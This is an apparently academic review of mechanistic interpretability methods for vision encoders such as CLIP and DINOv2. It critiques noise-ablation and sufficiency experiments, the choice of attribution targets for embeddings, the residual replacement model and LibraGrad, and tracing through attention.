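The experiment used the same number of random features as the circuit contains, but apparently didn't match them for activity. On a typical icon, about 95% of transcoder features are inactive, so a random draw of 162 would include only about eight active ones, whereas every feature in the circuit is active. The experiment shows that the circuit's features matter far more than random, mostly inactive ones. To show that tracing identifies the important features, the researchers would have to compare the circuit with equally active features that have little MassFlow.

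The noise may also distort the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared Gaussian noise with swapping a key word for a similar one, and the two methods identified different parts of the model as important. With noise, one attention head that normally helps the model appeared to harm it. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs, and recommend swapping. For icons, the equivalent could be replacing the circuit's activations with those from an icon for another concept.

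A sevenfold drop in probability can also correspond to a small change in the embedding. The appendix defines the probabilities using raw cosine similarities, but these could hardly produce a rise of 3.40. CLIP normally multiplies the similarities by about 100, and the experiment probably did the same. With that factor, a fall of 0.02 in the similarity to the correct label, relative to the other labels, can lower its probability sevenfold.

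### Keeping the circuit and removing the rest

If adding noise to the circuit ruins the answer, the circuit is necessary for that answer, at least under that kind of noise, but it may not be sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that needs two inputs, A and B. Damaging A alone stops the component from working, so A is necessary. But if both are damaged, repairing A alone doesn't make the component work again, so A is not sufficient.

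Ding and colleagues tested whether the circuit was sufficient by keeping it intact and adding strong noise to every other feature. The circuit alone recovered almost nothing, about the same as a random set of features of the same size. They then restored the other features from most to least active. They scored recovery as a ratio that equals 1 when the target has its original value. The score rose from 0.5038 with 3% of the outside features restored to 0.9848 with 4%. At 4%, the three controls, which used a random circuit, a random restoration order or both, scored between 0.2230 and 0.2412.

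Ding and colleagues call the circuit a "necessary backbone" that needs only a small complement of other features, but they do not say what their percentages are measured against. The most natural reading is all features outside the circuit. The twelve transcoders have 589,824 features, so the 4% restored to recover the answer would be about 23,600. Only about 5% of all features, or 29,500, are active on a typical icon. The researchers would therefore have had to restore about four fifths of the active features, while the circuit they interpret has 162 features on average. Even if the percentages referred only to active features, 4% would be about 1,200, or seven times the size of the circuit.

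The sudden jump is also odd. On the first reading, the strongest 17,700 outside features bring the score to only 0.50, and the next 5,900, all weaker, add almost as much again. These weaker features may be unusually important, but it seems more likely that CLIP's answer recovers once the remaining noise falls below some level. In that case, the jump is little evidence of what the features represent.

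The random-circuit control also adds little to the earlier noise test. The real circuit's features never return to normal in this control, however many others the researchers restore, so the low score only confirms the first experiment's finding that strong noise on those features is enough to ruin the answer. The recovery also implies that noise hardly affects inactive features, since the score at 4% is close to 1 even though more than half a million features still have noise applied to them. This makes it more likely that the random control in the first experiment disturbed very little.

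Studies of language models usually report sufficiency on a scale that subtracts the baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the output of interest, averaged over many inputs, and $\varnothing$ means that every node has been replaced by its average activation. A perfect circuit scores 1. Ding and colleagues remove features with noise instead, so their results do not convert exactly, but the circuit alone would score close to 0. If the baseline ratio is about 0.23, as the controls suggest, the circuit plus 3% of the outside features would score about 0.36.

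Small circuits in language models have similar problems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuits of SAE features whose interpreted versions had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), states that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. CLIP's icon circuits fall well short of that range on their own.

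Ding and colleagues compared the circuit with random features, but not with the 162 most active features on the same icon, a comparison that could strengthen the case for tracing. If restoring outside features worked equally well with those 162 in place of the circuit, activation alone would be as good a guide as tracing. If it worked much less well, the circuit would contain something that activation alone does not reveal.

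## What to trace back from when the output is an embedding

CLIP ViT-B/32 outputs a vector of 512 numbers, and DINOv2 Base outputs a vector of 768. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so tracing back from each one would produce hundreds of graphs without a clear interpretation. The researcher has to turn the embedding into a single target to trace back from, and different targets can give very different graphs for the same image.

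| Target | What the graph explains |
|---|---|
| A class score minus the mean score of all classes | Why the image scores higher for this class than for the average class |
| Similarity to one text | Why the image matches "dog", including reasons that apply equally to "cat" |
| Similarity to one text minus similarity to another | Why the image matches "dog" better than "cat" |
| Softmax probability of a label | Why this label beats its closest competitors |
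| Similarity to another image | What the encoder treats as common to both images |
| Activation of one internal feature | What activates that feature |

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the first target for a supervised vision transformer and the last to trace how the network builds features such as curve detectors.

### "Dog", or "dog" and not "cat"

Suppose the text embedding for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "cat" is (0.8, −0.6). In a picture of a dog, feature A responds to fur and adds (5, 0) to the image embedding, while feature B responds to a long snout and adds (0, 1). A feature's credit is the dot product of the vector it adds and the target's direction. For similarity to "dog", A gets 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 and B gets 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so fur seems to account for most of the similarity.

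For "dog" minus "cat", the direction is (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, −0.6) = (0, 1.2). B now gets 1.2, and A gets 0 because fur is equally good evidence for a dog and for a cat.

Subtracting the mean over all classes is a compromise, and its effect depends on the set of classes. If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes, A still gets 0. Adding a class "boat" with embedding (−0.8, 0.6) changes the direction for "dog" minus the mean to (0.53, 0.4), so A gets 2.67 and B gets 0.4. A's score is no longer 0 because fur distinguishes dogs from boats.

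A softmax probability gives more weight to close competitors. If $t_c$ is the text embedding of label $c$, $p_c$ its probability and $\tau$ the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities (about 100), then the direction for the logarithm of the probability is

$$\tau\Big(t_c - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\,t_{c'}\Big).$$

When all labels are about equally likely, this vector is the label's text embedding minus the average of all text embeddings, apart from the factor $\tau$. When the label is "dog" and "cat" is the only serious competitor, it points in the same direction as the "dog" embedding minus the "cat" embedding. The credits shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of its answer, so their absolute sizes are hard to compare between images.

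The icon graphs of Ding and colleagues start from the similarity to one word, so they may contain many features like A. A feature for black outlines or a cartoon style could raise an icon's similarity to hundreds of concepts and still get much of the credit for "angry". This might be one reason perceptual features dominate their circuits at every depth. Tracing two words and subtracting the results would not solve the problem, because MassFlow ignores negative edges. They would have to trace back from the difference between the two similarities.

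A text target also makes the graph depend on the text encoder's peculiarities. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the final class token of several CLIP models and looked for features that strongly affected a text's similarity score but did not match its intended meaning. They found hundreds, many due to words with several meanings or to compound nouns. In such cases, the graph may correctly show why the image matched the text embedding, even though that embedding does not represent what the researcher meant.

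### What normalising the embedding does to the credits

The credits above come from dot products, but CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which also divides by their lengths. The image embedding in the example is (5, 1), with a length of about 5.10, so its similarity to "dog" is 4.6/5.10 = 0.90.

A researcher can hold this length fixed at its value for the image, just as attribution graphs hold the divisors of the normalisation steps fixed. Every credit is then divided by 5.10, and the credits add up to the similarity. The alternative is to take into account that each feature also changes the length. If feature $j$ writes $v_j$, the embedding is $x$, the text embedding $t$ has length 1 and the similarity is $s$, the credit becomes

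$$\frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(v_j\cdot t \;-\; s\,\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

Dreyer and colleagues derive a version of this formula that also covers CLIP's final normalisation layer. The second term reduces the credit of any feature that points in the same direction as the whole embedding. Its effect in the example is drastic:

| Target and method | Credit of A | Credit of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
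| "Dog", length fixed | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| "Dog", length free to change | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| "Dog" minus "cat", length fixed | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "Dog" minus "cat", length free to change | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |

When the embedding's length is allowed to vary, the credits always add up to zero, because making the whole embedding longer doesn't change its direction. A's credit for "dog" becomes negative because slightly more fur would turn the embedding away from "dog" and towards a direction shared by dogs and cats.

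Removing A would lower the similarity to "dog" from 0.90 to 0.60, a drop of 0.30 that neither method predicts. The fixed-length credit of 0.78 is too large, and the free-length credit of −0.08 has the wrong sign. For B, the real drop is 0.10, close to both estimates. The formula is a linear approximation, so it is accurate for features that make up a small part of the embedding but not for one that makes up most of it.

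The second term may matter little in practice. Dreyer and colleagues removed features from ImageNet pictures in order of credit and measured how quickly CLIP's score for the label fell. Lower numbers mean a better ranking. The gradient, which includes the second term, scored about 17, and so did a simpler method that multiplies each feature's activation by its alignment with the text. Alignment alone scored 20, and a random order scored over 25.

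Holding the image embedding's length fixed is safe when explaining which label scores highest. Dividing by that length scales every similarity by the same factor, so it can't change which text is closest.

### Two substitutes for a text in DINOv2

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so Ding and colleagues built a target for each concept from their icons. Their first target, PROTO, is the cosine similarity between the icon's embedding $v(x)$ and the average embedding of the concept's reference icons. Their second, PROJ, replaces this average with a vector built from transcoder features:

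$$u_c(x) = \sum_{i\in I_c(x)} z_i(x)\,f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, \qquad \text{target} = \cos\big(v(x),\,u_c(x)\big).$$

$I_c(x)$ is the set of features most strongly associated with concept $c$, $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the icon, and $f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}$ is its decoder direction.

The two targets gave similar distributions of MassFlow over the layers and similar mixes of perceptual, object, abstract and textual features. These distributions and mixes also resembled CLIP's, but textual paths were weaker than in CLIP with either target.

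The PROJ target is partly circular, because the vector that stands for the concept comes from the same icon the graph is meant to explain. Suppose two features write (3, 0) and (0, 4), giving the embedding (3, 4). If the researcher links the first feature to the concept, the target direction is (1, 0) and that feature gets all the direct credit. Linking the second feature instead would give it all the credit. The last step of the graph therefore reflects how the researcher selected the features, and is not evidence that DINOv2 uses them to represent the concept. Earlier steps can still be informative, since they show what activated the selected features. PROJ is then close to tracing from a group of internal features.

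PROTO avoids this problem because the reference icons are separate from the traced ones. But an average over icons also includes whatever the icons share, such as a plain background, so features for these things get credit just as fur did for "dog". Subtracting the average embedding of all concepts would remove most of this shared part.

The agreement between the two targets is weak support for either, because MassFlow tends to favour early layers whatever the target. The weaker text route is more interesting, but it may partly reflect the choice of target. Nearly all the icons in the collection are pictures without the target word. If the averages include all of a concept's reference icons, an icon that only spells out "SELL" may have little in common with the average for "sell", even in an encoder that recognises letters well. CLIP's text embedding may be much closer to the written word.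 Tracing CLIP from average icon embeddings as well would show how much of the difference comes from the encoder and how much from the target.

### Dividing a similarity between pairs of parts

A similarity depends on two inputs, but an attribution graph usually traces only one. In the example, the text embedding (0.8, 0.6) might come from the caption "furry dog", with "furry" contributing (0.8, 0) and "dog" contributing (0, 0.6). The similarity can then be divided among pairs of one image feature and one word. Feature A and "furry" contribute 4.0, feature B and "dog" contribute 0.6, and the other two pairs contribute nothing.

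Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, do this for real CLIP models. They start from a black image $r_a$ and a caption made of padding tokens $r_b$, and consider the part of the score that requires both the real image $a$ and the real caption $b$:

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b).$$

They then move in small steps from the empty inputs to the real ones and average each encoder's derivatives along the way. Multiplying the two sets of averages gives a credit for each pair of patch and word. The credits add up to the expression above, apart from the error due to the finite number of steps. That expression is close to the similarity itself only if the empty inputs give scores near zero.

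Moeller and colleagues tested their method on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 using captioned COCO photographs. For objects named in the captions, the patch with the highest credit lay inside the object's bounding box 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the next best method. When they paired the word for one object with the region of another, the credit was negative in 65.6% of cases, so a mismatch often lowers CLIP's similarity score. A graph with only positive edges, like those of Ding and colleagues, would not show this.

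The same method works for two images, assigning a credit to every pair of patches, so it could also apply to DINOv2. Adding it to an attribution graph would split each edge that enters the target by word, or by part of the second image. A researcher could then see whether a "fire" feature contributes through "angry" or another word in a longer caption. As with feature graphs, a credit at one patch may concern something elsewhere in the image, because Moeller and colleagues assign credit to activations near the end of the encoder.

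In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) hide random sets of patches and words and record how the image–text similarity changes. They fit the results with a sum of a constant, a credit for each patch or word, and a credit for each pair, including pairs within the image. If two patches matter only when both are visible, for example because they form a face together, the pair gets the credit. An ordinary attribution graph can't reliably show this because it holds attention fixed. In this method, the encoder recalculates attention for every masked image.

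The amount of computation grows quickly, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues save time by encoding the masked images and masked texts separately and then comparing every image with every text, so 100 of each give 10,000 similarities from 200 encoder runs. They can also restrict the fit to the 72 most important patches and words, or 2,556 pairs. Images with many hidden patches are unlike CLIP's training data, so they can set the masking to keep most patches visible. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the approach to a CLIP model for biomedical images.

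### Tracing an embedding without a label

It is also possible to do without a text, a class or a second image. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, keep a copy of the image's own embedding $f(x)$ fixed and use its dot product with the embedding of a changed image $\tilde{x}$ as the target:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde{x}).$$

Tracing back from the dot product with the image's own embedding is equivalent to explaining each number in the embedding separately and weighting each explanation by that number's value, but it takes only one calculation. With a suitable attribution method, the credits add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a constant. The target has to be a dot product because cosine similarity to the image's own embedding is already at its maximum of 1, so every feature would get zero credit if the embedding's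 length were free to change.

Chatzoudis and colleagues apply the same idea to a reconstructed MLP output in CLIP with their contribution scores. For DINOv2, a target of this kind would give a graph of what makes up the embedding. It would avoid the circularity of PROJ because the target is not meant to represent a concept.

Its weakness is that large, common features dominate. For the embedding (5, 1), A gets a credit of 25 and B, the snout, gets 1, only 4% of the total. Subtracting an average embedding from the fixed copy would help. If the average for pet photographs is (5, 0), the remaining direction is (0, 1), and B gets all the credit. But the graph then depends on which comparison group the researcher chooses.

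### One target for an embedding with many uses

A target measures the embedding along one direction, so a feature that writes orthogonally to that direction gets no direct attribution, however active it is. This may be acceptable for a supervised classifier, whose output is class scores. But CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings are also used for image search, for clustering and as input to other models, and these uses may depend on features that the graph leaves out.

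Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Into the Rabbit Hull* how much this can matter for DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on its final tokens and fitted linear read-outs for three tasks: classifying pictures, labelling regions and estimating depth. They measured a feature's importance for a task by multiplying its average activation by its effect on the read-out. This is the same calculation as a direct edge to the target, averaged over many images. The tasks relied on different features, often with little overlap. Classification used the widest range, including features active everywhere except on the object. Region labelling relied on boundary features, and depth estimation on three groups of visual depth cues. A graph traced from a class average could therefore miss many of the features that the other two tasks rely on.

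Even for one task, how the embedding is read matters. Dreyer and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings were more likely than comparisons with text to rely on accidental patterns in the classifiers' training data. A graph traced from the image's similarity to a text might therefore show no shortcut even when a classifier that uses the same embedding relies on one. An audit of that classifier should trace back from its own score.

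Language-model researchers often start with a well-defined task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that vision models often lack such tasks, and that averaging graphs over a class may not help because the model can use different pathways for two images of the same class. Tracing each image from several targets would at least show which features matter for only one target.

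## A replacement model built on the residual stream

A graph made from transcoders represents a transformer layer's MLP as features that a person can label, but represents attention only as saved weights on the edges. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead describes what passes from one layer to the next, without modeling the MLP or attention separately. A team at Yonsei University trained SAEs on the residual stream at successive layers of three Base-size encoders (a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2) and linked the features of each layer to those of the next.

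An attribution graph built on the residual stream has one kind of feature and needs edges only between adjacent layers. The residual stream after layer 5, taken over all tokens, contains everything that later layers receive, so earlier layers can affect later ones only through it. With transcoders, a feature at layer 1 can have an edge to any later layer.

The graph doesn't show what happens inside a layer. If a "green" feature and a "round" feature lead to an "apple" feature one layer later, either an attention head or the MLP may have combined them. The study measures both only through gradients and lists this as a limitation. A property that the encoder computes once and then keeps also appears as a new node at every layer, because each layer has its own SAE.

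In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead use whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. They study a supervised vision transformer and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. To test a connection, they replace the values it carries with those from a copy of the picture in which an image generator has painted over the object. Their circuits show which parts of the encoder pass information to which others, but not what that information is about.

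### Estimating an edge with attribution patching

Activation patching measures a feature's effect by changing its activation and running the network again, which takes one run per feature. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes how to estimate this effect by multiplying the change by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation in the network.

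The residual replacement model uses this shortcut for edges. The importance of the edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u\to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d\;(u-u').$$

Here $m$ is the target, a class score minus the mean score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. For a feature that is inactive on most images, $u'$ is 0. Suppose "round" has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. Raising it by 1 would raise "apple" by 0.5, and raising "apple" by 1 would raise the class score by 2. The edge is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. An edge in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues measures only the effect on the next feature. The edge here also includes that feature's effect on the target, so it is zero if the next feature doesn't affect the target.

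Nanda found that the approximation works fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for a whole residual-stream vector. A single SAE feature is only a small part of that vector, so the approximation may work better for it, but the estimates can still be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and real effects for the edges of a small language model and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered known circuits better overall than a much slower method based on real patching. The estimates seem to be more useful for identifying important edges than for measuring their effects.

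### Choosing the nodes

The search for a circuit starts at the last layer with features, where it keeps the k features that matter most for the target. At the layer before, it scores each feature by the sum of its edges to the features already kept, and again keeps the top k. It repeats this until it reaches the first layer.

Earlier methods scored a feature by its edges to all later features, including those outside the circuit. Suppose the circuit already contains "apple". Feature A has a single edge, of 3, to "apple", while feature B has an edge of 1 to "apple" and edges of 0.1 to each of 40 features outside the circuit. The older rule ranks B higher, with a total of 5, but the new one ranks A higher because A does more to explain the circuit found so far. Choosing a fixed percentage of the features, or adding features until their importance passes a threshold, gives nearly the same scores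 as choosing the top k.

### Adding up over the patches

The supervised encoder has 197 tokens, and a feature on one token can affect a feature on any other. Each pair of features therefore has 197 × 197 = 38,809 token pairs. Calculating these separately takes one backward pass for every downstream feature at every token. The study needs only their total, so it adds up the downstream feature over all tokens, weighted by its effect on the target, and runs a single backward pass from the sum:

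$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\nabla_{d_j}m\,\nabla_{u_i}d_j\,(u_i-u_i') = \sum_{i}\nabla_{u_i}\Big[\sum_{j}(\nabla_{d_j}m)\,d_j\Big](u_i-u_i').$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ run over the tokens, and the backward pass treats the weights $\nabla_{d_j}m$ as constants. This makes the calculation faster by a factor of about 200, roughly the number of tokens, so a graph takes a few seconds on one GPU.

The shortcut adds no additional error, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. It also applies the SAE to each token before summing, which avoids the large errors Der and colleagues found when they applied a single-token SAE to averaged activations. However, the graph no longer shows which patches exchanged information.

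### Correcting the gradients

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows why multiplying gradients by activations gives poor results in transformers. One cause is normalisation. Doubling every number in a token's vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the gradient has almost no component along the token's vector. Multiplying the two therefore gives a credit close to zero, even though the normalised vector depends entirely on the token's vector.

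Products cause the opposite error. For $y = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18, which is twice the output. Attention contains such a product, since it multiplies each token's content by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

LibraGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats certain quantities as constants in the backward pass, including the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps, and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. In the example, holding one of the two factors constant gives 3 × 3 = 9, the correct total. Mehri and colleagues prove that the credits, including those for the network's bias terms, then add up to the output.

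The corrections were tested by hiding an image's patches in order of the importance assigned to them and measuring how quickly the classifier stopped giving its original answer. On a small vision transformer called EVA2-S, the score was 71.7 with every correction and 48.0 with none (higher is better). Leaving out only the normalisation correction lowered the score to 49.9, while leaving out only the attention correction lowered it to 65.2.

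The residual replacement model extends LibraGrad to its SAEs, which also divide each activation by a measure of its spread. It leaves out the bias terms, so its credits no longer add up exactly.

Like LibraGrad, the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed. Besides removing noise, LibraGrad changes what the gradient measures, because a corrected edge no longer includes a feature's effect on the attention weights.

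### The test on 1,500 images

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images with three measures. To remove a feature, they set it to its median activation. The faithfulness $f(C)$ of a circuit $C$ is the share of the target that the circuit recovers by itself, scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full graph $G$ scores 1.

Completeness is $f(G\setminus C)$, the share that remains after removing the circuit from the full graph. Low values are better, so the study reports 1 minus completeness. Causality is the average relative drop in the circuit's later nodes after removing its nodes at an earlier layer.

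Each cell gives the results for the supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, in that order and in per cent.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 / 27.0 / 27.5 | 78.1 / 84.4 / 90.1 | 35.6 / 31.1 / 33.9 |
| Features, older selection rule | 64.9 / 50.7 / 58.9 | 94.2 / 99.3 / 99.0 | 46.9 / 40.3 / 42.2 |
| Features, new selection rule | 74.2 / 52.2 / 64.1 | 93.4 / 99.2 / 98.8 | 48.6 / 43.0 / 43.4 |
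| Features, new rule and LibraGrad | 94.1 / 82.3 / 85.1 | 99.6 / 99.7 / 99.8 | 54.5 / 53.8 / 54.8 |
| Neurons, new rule and LibraGrad | 61.4 / 32.4 / 42.8 | 94.2 / 95.4 / 94.4 | not measured |

LibraGrad accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness. In CLIP, it adds 30 points, while the new selection rule adds 1.5. Features also do much better than neurons under the same procedure, which supports using SAEs.

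The researchers built circuits of eleven sizes, from none of a layer's features to all of them, and each reported faithfulness score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This area must give more weight to large circuits than to small ones. The empty circuit scores 0 by definition, so a plain average over the eleven sizes could not exceed 91%, yet the supervised transformer scores 94.1%.

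If the horizontal axis is the share of features kept, half of the area comes from circuits with 50–100% of the features. A circuit that recovered nothing until it contained every feature would then score about 25%, because a straight line joins the last two points. Random circuits score only slightly more. The 94.1% score would then show that the features are ranked well, but it would be little evidence about the circuits that people read, which have three nodes per layer. The study gives no separate score for circuits that small.

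Completeness barely separates good circuits from bad ones. Random features already score 78–90%, and neuron circuits found without LibraGrad or the new rule score 94–97%, even though their faithfulness is only 23–29%, no better than that of random features. Removing any large part of a layer seems to ruin the output.

A causality score near 54% means that the later nodes lose about half of their activation on average, compared with about a third in random circuits. The researchers also re-implemented an earlier method for convolutional networks that selects units by their effect on other layers. It scored 55–57% on causality but only 37–56% on faithfulness, so strong links inside a circuit don't guarantee that it explains the output.

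The way TopK selects features may help explain why the scores for links are modest. A feature just outside the top k has an activation of zero, but a small change elsewhere can lift it into the top k and make its activation jump. A gradient taken before the change predicts no effect on that feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied five pairs of SAEs on adjacent layers of small language models. Switching off one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it made up 73–84% of the total squared change.

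Li then used the gradients to predict every feature's value before the cut-off and selected the top k again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But it made predictions of the language model's output worse. Gradient-based edges may therefore show what affects the answer better than they show which features activate each other. This would fit the high faithfulness and lower causality in the table. Nobody has repeated the experiment on an image encoder, where summing over about 200 tokens may smooth out many of the jumps.

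### Labelling 6,600 features

A circuit is readable only if its features have meaningful names. The researchers labelled 200 features from each of eleven layers in each encoder, or 6,600 in total. (The published circuits run from layer 0 to layer 10, so the twelfth layer appears to have no nodes.) For each feature, they looked at the patches and pictures that activated it most, and at those pictures' classes. The patches were essential for early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch that is easy to overlook in a whole picture.

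The researchers sorted the features into eleven categories, including line, colour, texture, object, position, "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", and checked each other's labels. Colour and line features dominate the early layers of all three encoders, and features for objects and other meaningful content become more common with depth. One feature at layer 5 of the supervised transformer responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

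The blind ratings that favoured features over neurons came from the researchers and 16 students without training in the field. These ratings support the claim that the features are readable, but they don't show that each label is correct, because the labels are based on the strongest activations and a feature may respond more weakly to other things.

### Green, round, Granny Smith

The study's main example is a circuit with three nodes per layer that traces how the supervised transformer classifies a picture of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green make up most of the circuit from layer 0 to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that activates only for Granny Smith apples appears at layer 9 and dominates the classification from there on.

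Many of the edges seem to connect features that the residual stream carried forward, rather than show the encoder computing new ones. For every feature in the circuit, the next-layer feature that writes in the most similar direction was also in the circuit. The strongest edges also led to the most similar features, except between layers 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 8 and 9.

New features are most likely to form at those exceptions. Between layers 3 and 4, two features have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a later one, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62, so the later feature looks like a combination of the two. Between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears, the error node seems to play a large part. The most interesting step in the circuit, which combines colour and shape into a particular fruit, therefore depends partly on activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

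The error nodes may be larger than the study's 15% limit suggests. The study divides the squared error by the activation's squared length instead of its variation around the average, which makes the limit easier to meet.

The apple circuit also describes only one picture. To see how far circuits generalise, the researchers compared circuits with 100 features per layer across pairs of pictures. Circuits for two pictures of the same class overlapped more in the later layers, while the overlap for pictures of different classes stayed low in every layer. Another picture of a Granny Smith might therefore activate the same final features through different early ones.

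Other circuits are less tidy. The CLIP circuits for a wall clock and an oscilloscope both begin with background features and share one of them, at layer 1. A circuit for a freight car includes a feature for graffiti.

### Curves and positions

The same method can explain an internal feature by using that feature's activation as the target instead of the class score. The researchers did this for a feature at layer 3 of the supervised transformer that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour contrast features at layer 0 feed a line detector at layer 1, which feeds a simpler curve detector at layer 2. That curve detector and other line detectors feed the layer 3 feature. The researchers found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP. Curve detectors also form in much the same way in InceptionV1, although it is a convolutional network.

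The curve labels have better support than most because the researchers tested them on artificial images of curves that varied in angle and curvature. They recorded each detector's strongest response at each angle. Each detector responded to a particular range of angles, and together the detectors covered the full circle.

To find position detectors, they calculated the mutual information between a feature's activity and the location of the patch:

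$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally common everywhere scores 0. With a 14 × 14 grid and natural logarithms, a feature that is always active along one row and never elsewhere scores 0.26. The study counted features scoring above 0.05 as position detectors. Together, these detectors cover the whole image. In early layers they respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and in later layers to broader areas.

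One circuit leads to a layer 3 feature that activates on the left side of objects. Two narrow position detectors at layer 0 feed a broader one at layer 1, which contributes to the layer 3 feature together with other features and the error node at layer 2. In CLIP, a detector for the bottom of the picture and an object detector both feed a feature for the background at the bottom. Position detectors thus seem to help the encoder separate an object from its surroundings as well as record where each patch lies.

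## Following information between patches through attention

The circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sum each feature over all patches, so they can't show, for example, how information from the patches covering a boat's hull reached the class token. MLP layers and transcoders work on one token at a time, so only attention can move that information between tokens. A graph that traces an output back to particular patches therefore must account for attention, and researchers have done most of this work on language models.

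### What a head moves

Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and two further matrices determine what token $i$ receives:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{token } i \text{ receives}\ \ A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j \ \ \text{from token } j.$$

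Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors after normalisation, $d$ is the dimension of a query vector, and the softmax makes the weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. The attention weight scales what one token receives from another, while the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine its content. These matrices can pass on a feature's direction, turn it into another one or remove it, so a map of attention weights does not show what information moved. For example, if the class token attends strongly to a red patch through a head whose matrices remove colour, it receives no information about red from that head.

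Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to divide an edge between two features among the heads that carried it. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)\top}\,W_O^h W_V^h\,f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}\big)\,A^h_{ts},$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's token to the source's.

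This only works well if each edge crosses a single attention layer. In a Base-size encoder with twelve heads per layer, a vector can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13 options per layer. Five layers give 13⁵, or 371,293, routes, not counting the different tokens the vector could pass through. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and linked only adjacent layers, as in the residual replacement model. They had also tried sparse substitutes for the attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. The drawback of linking residual-stream SAEs is that edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the input at hand.

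### Why the head looked there

An attribution graph with fixed attention weights shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token it came from. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in an example where the model had to complete the acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it acted mainly by changing where the heads attended.

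Sometimes the missing part, where the attention heads attend, is the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer drew on fairly generic features at the word "banana", with no difference that would explain a yes or a no. The heads did differ, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another set when it did not.

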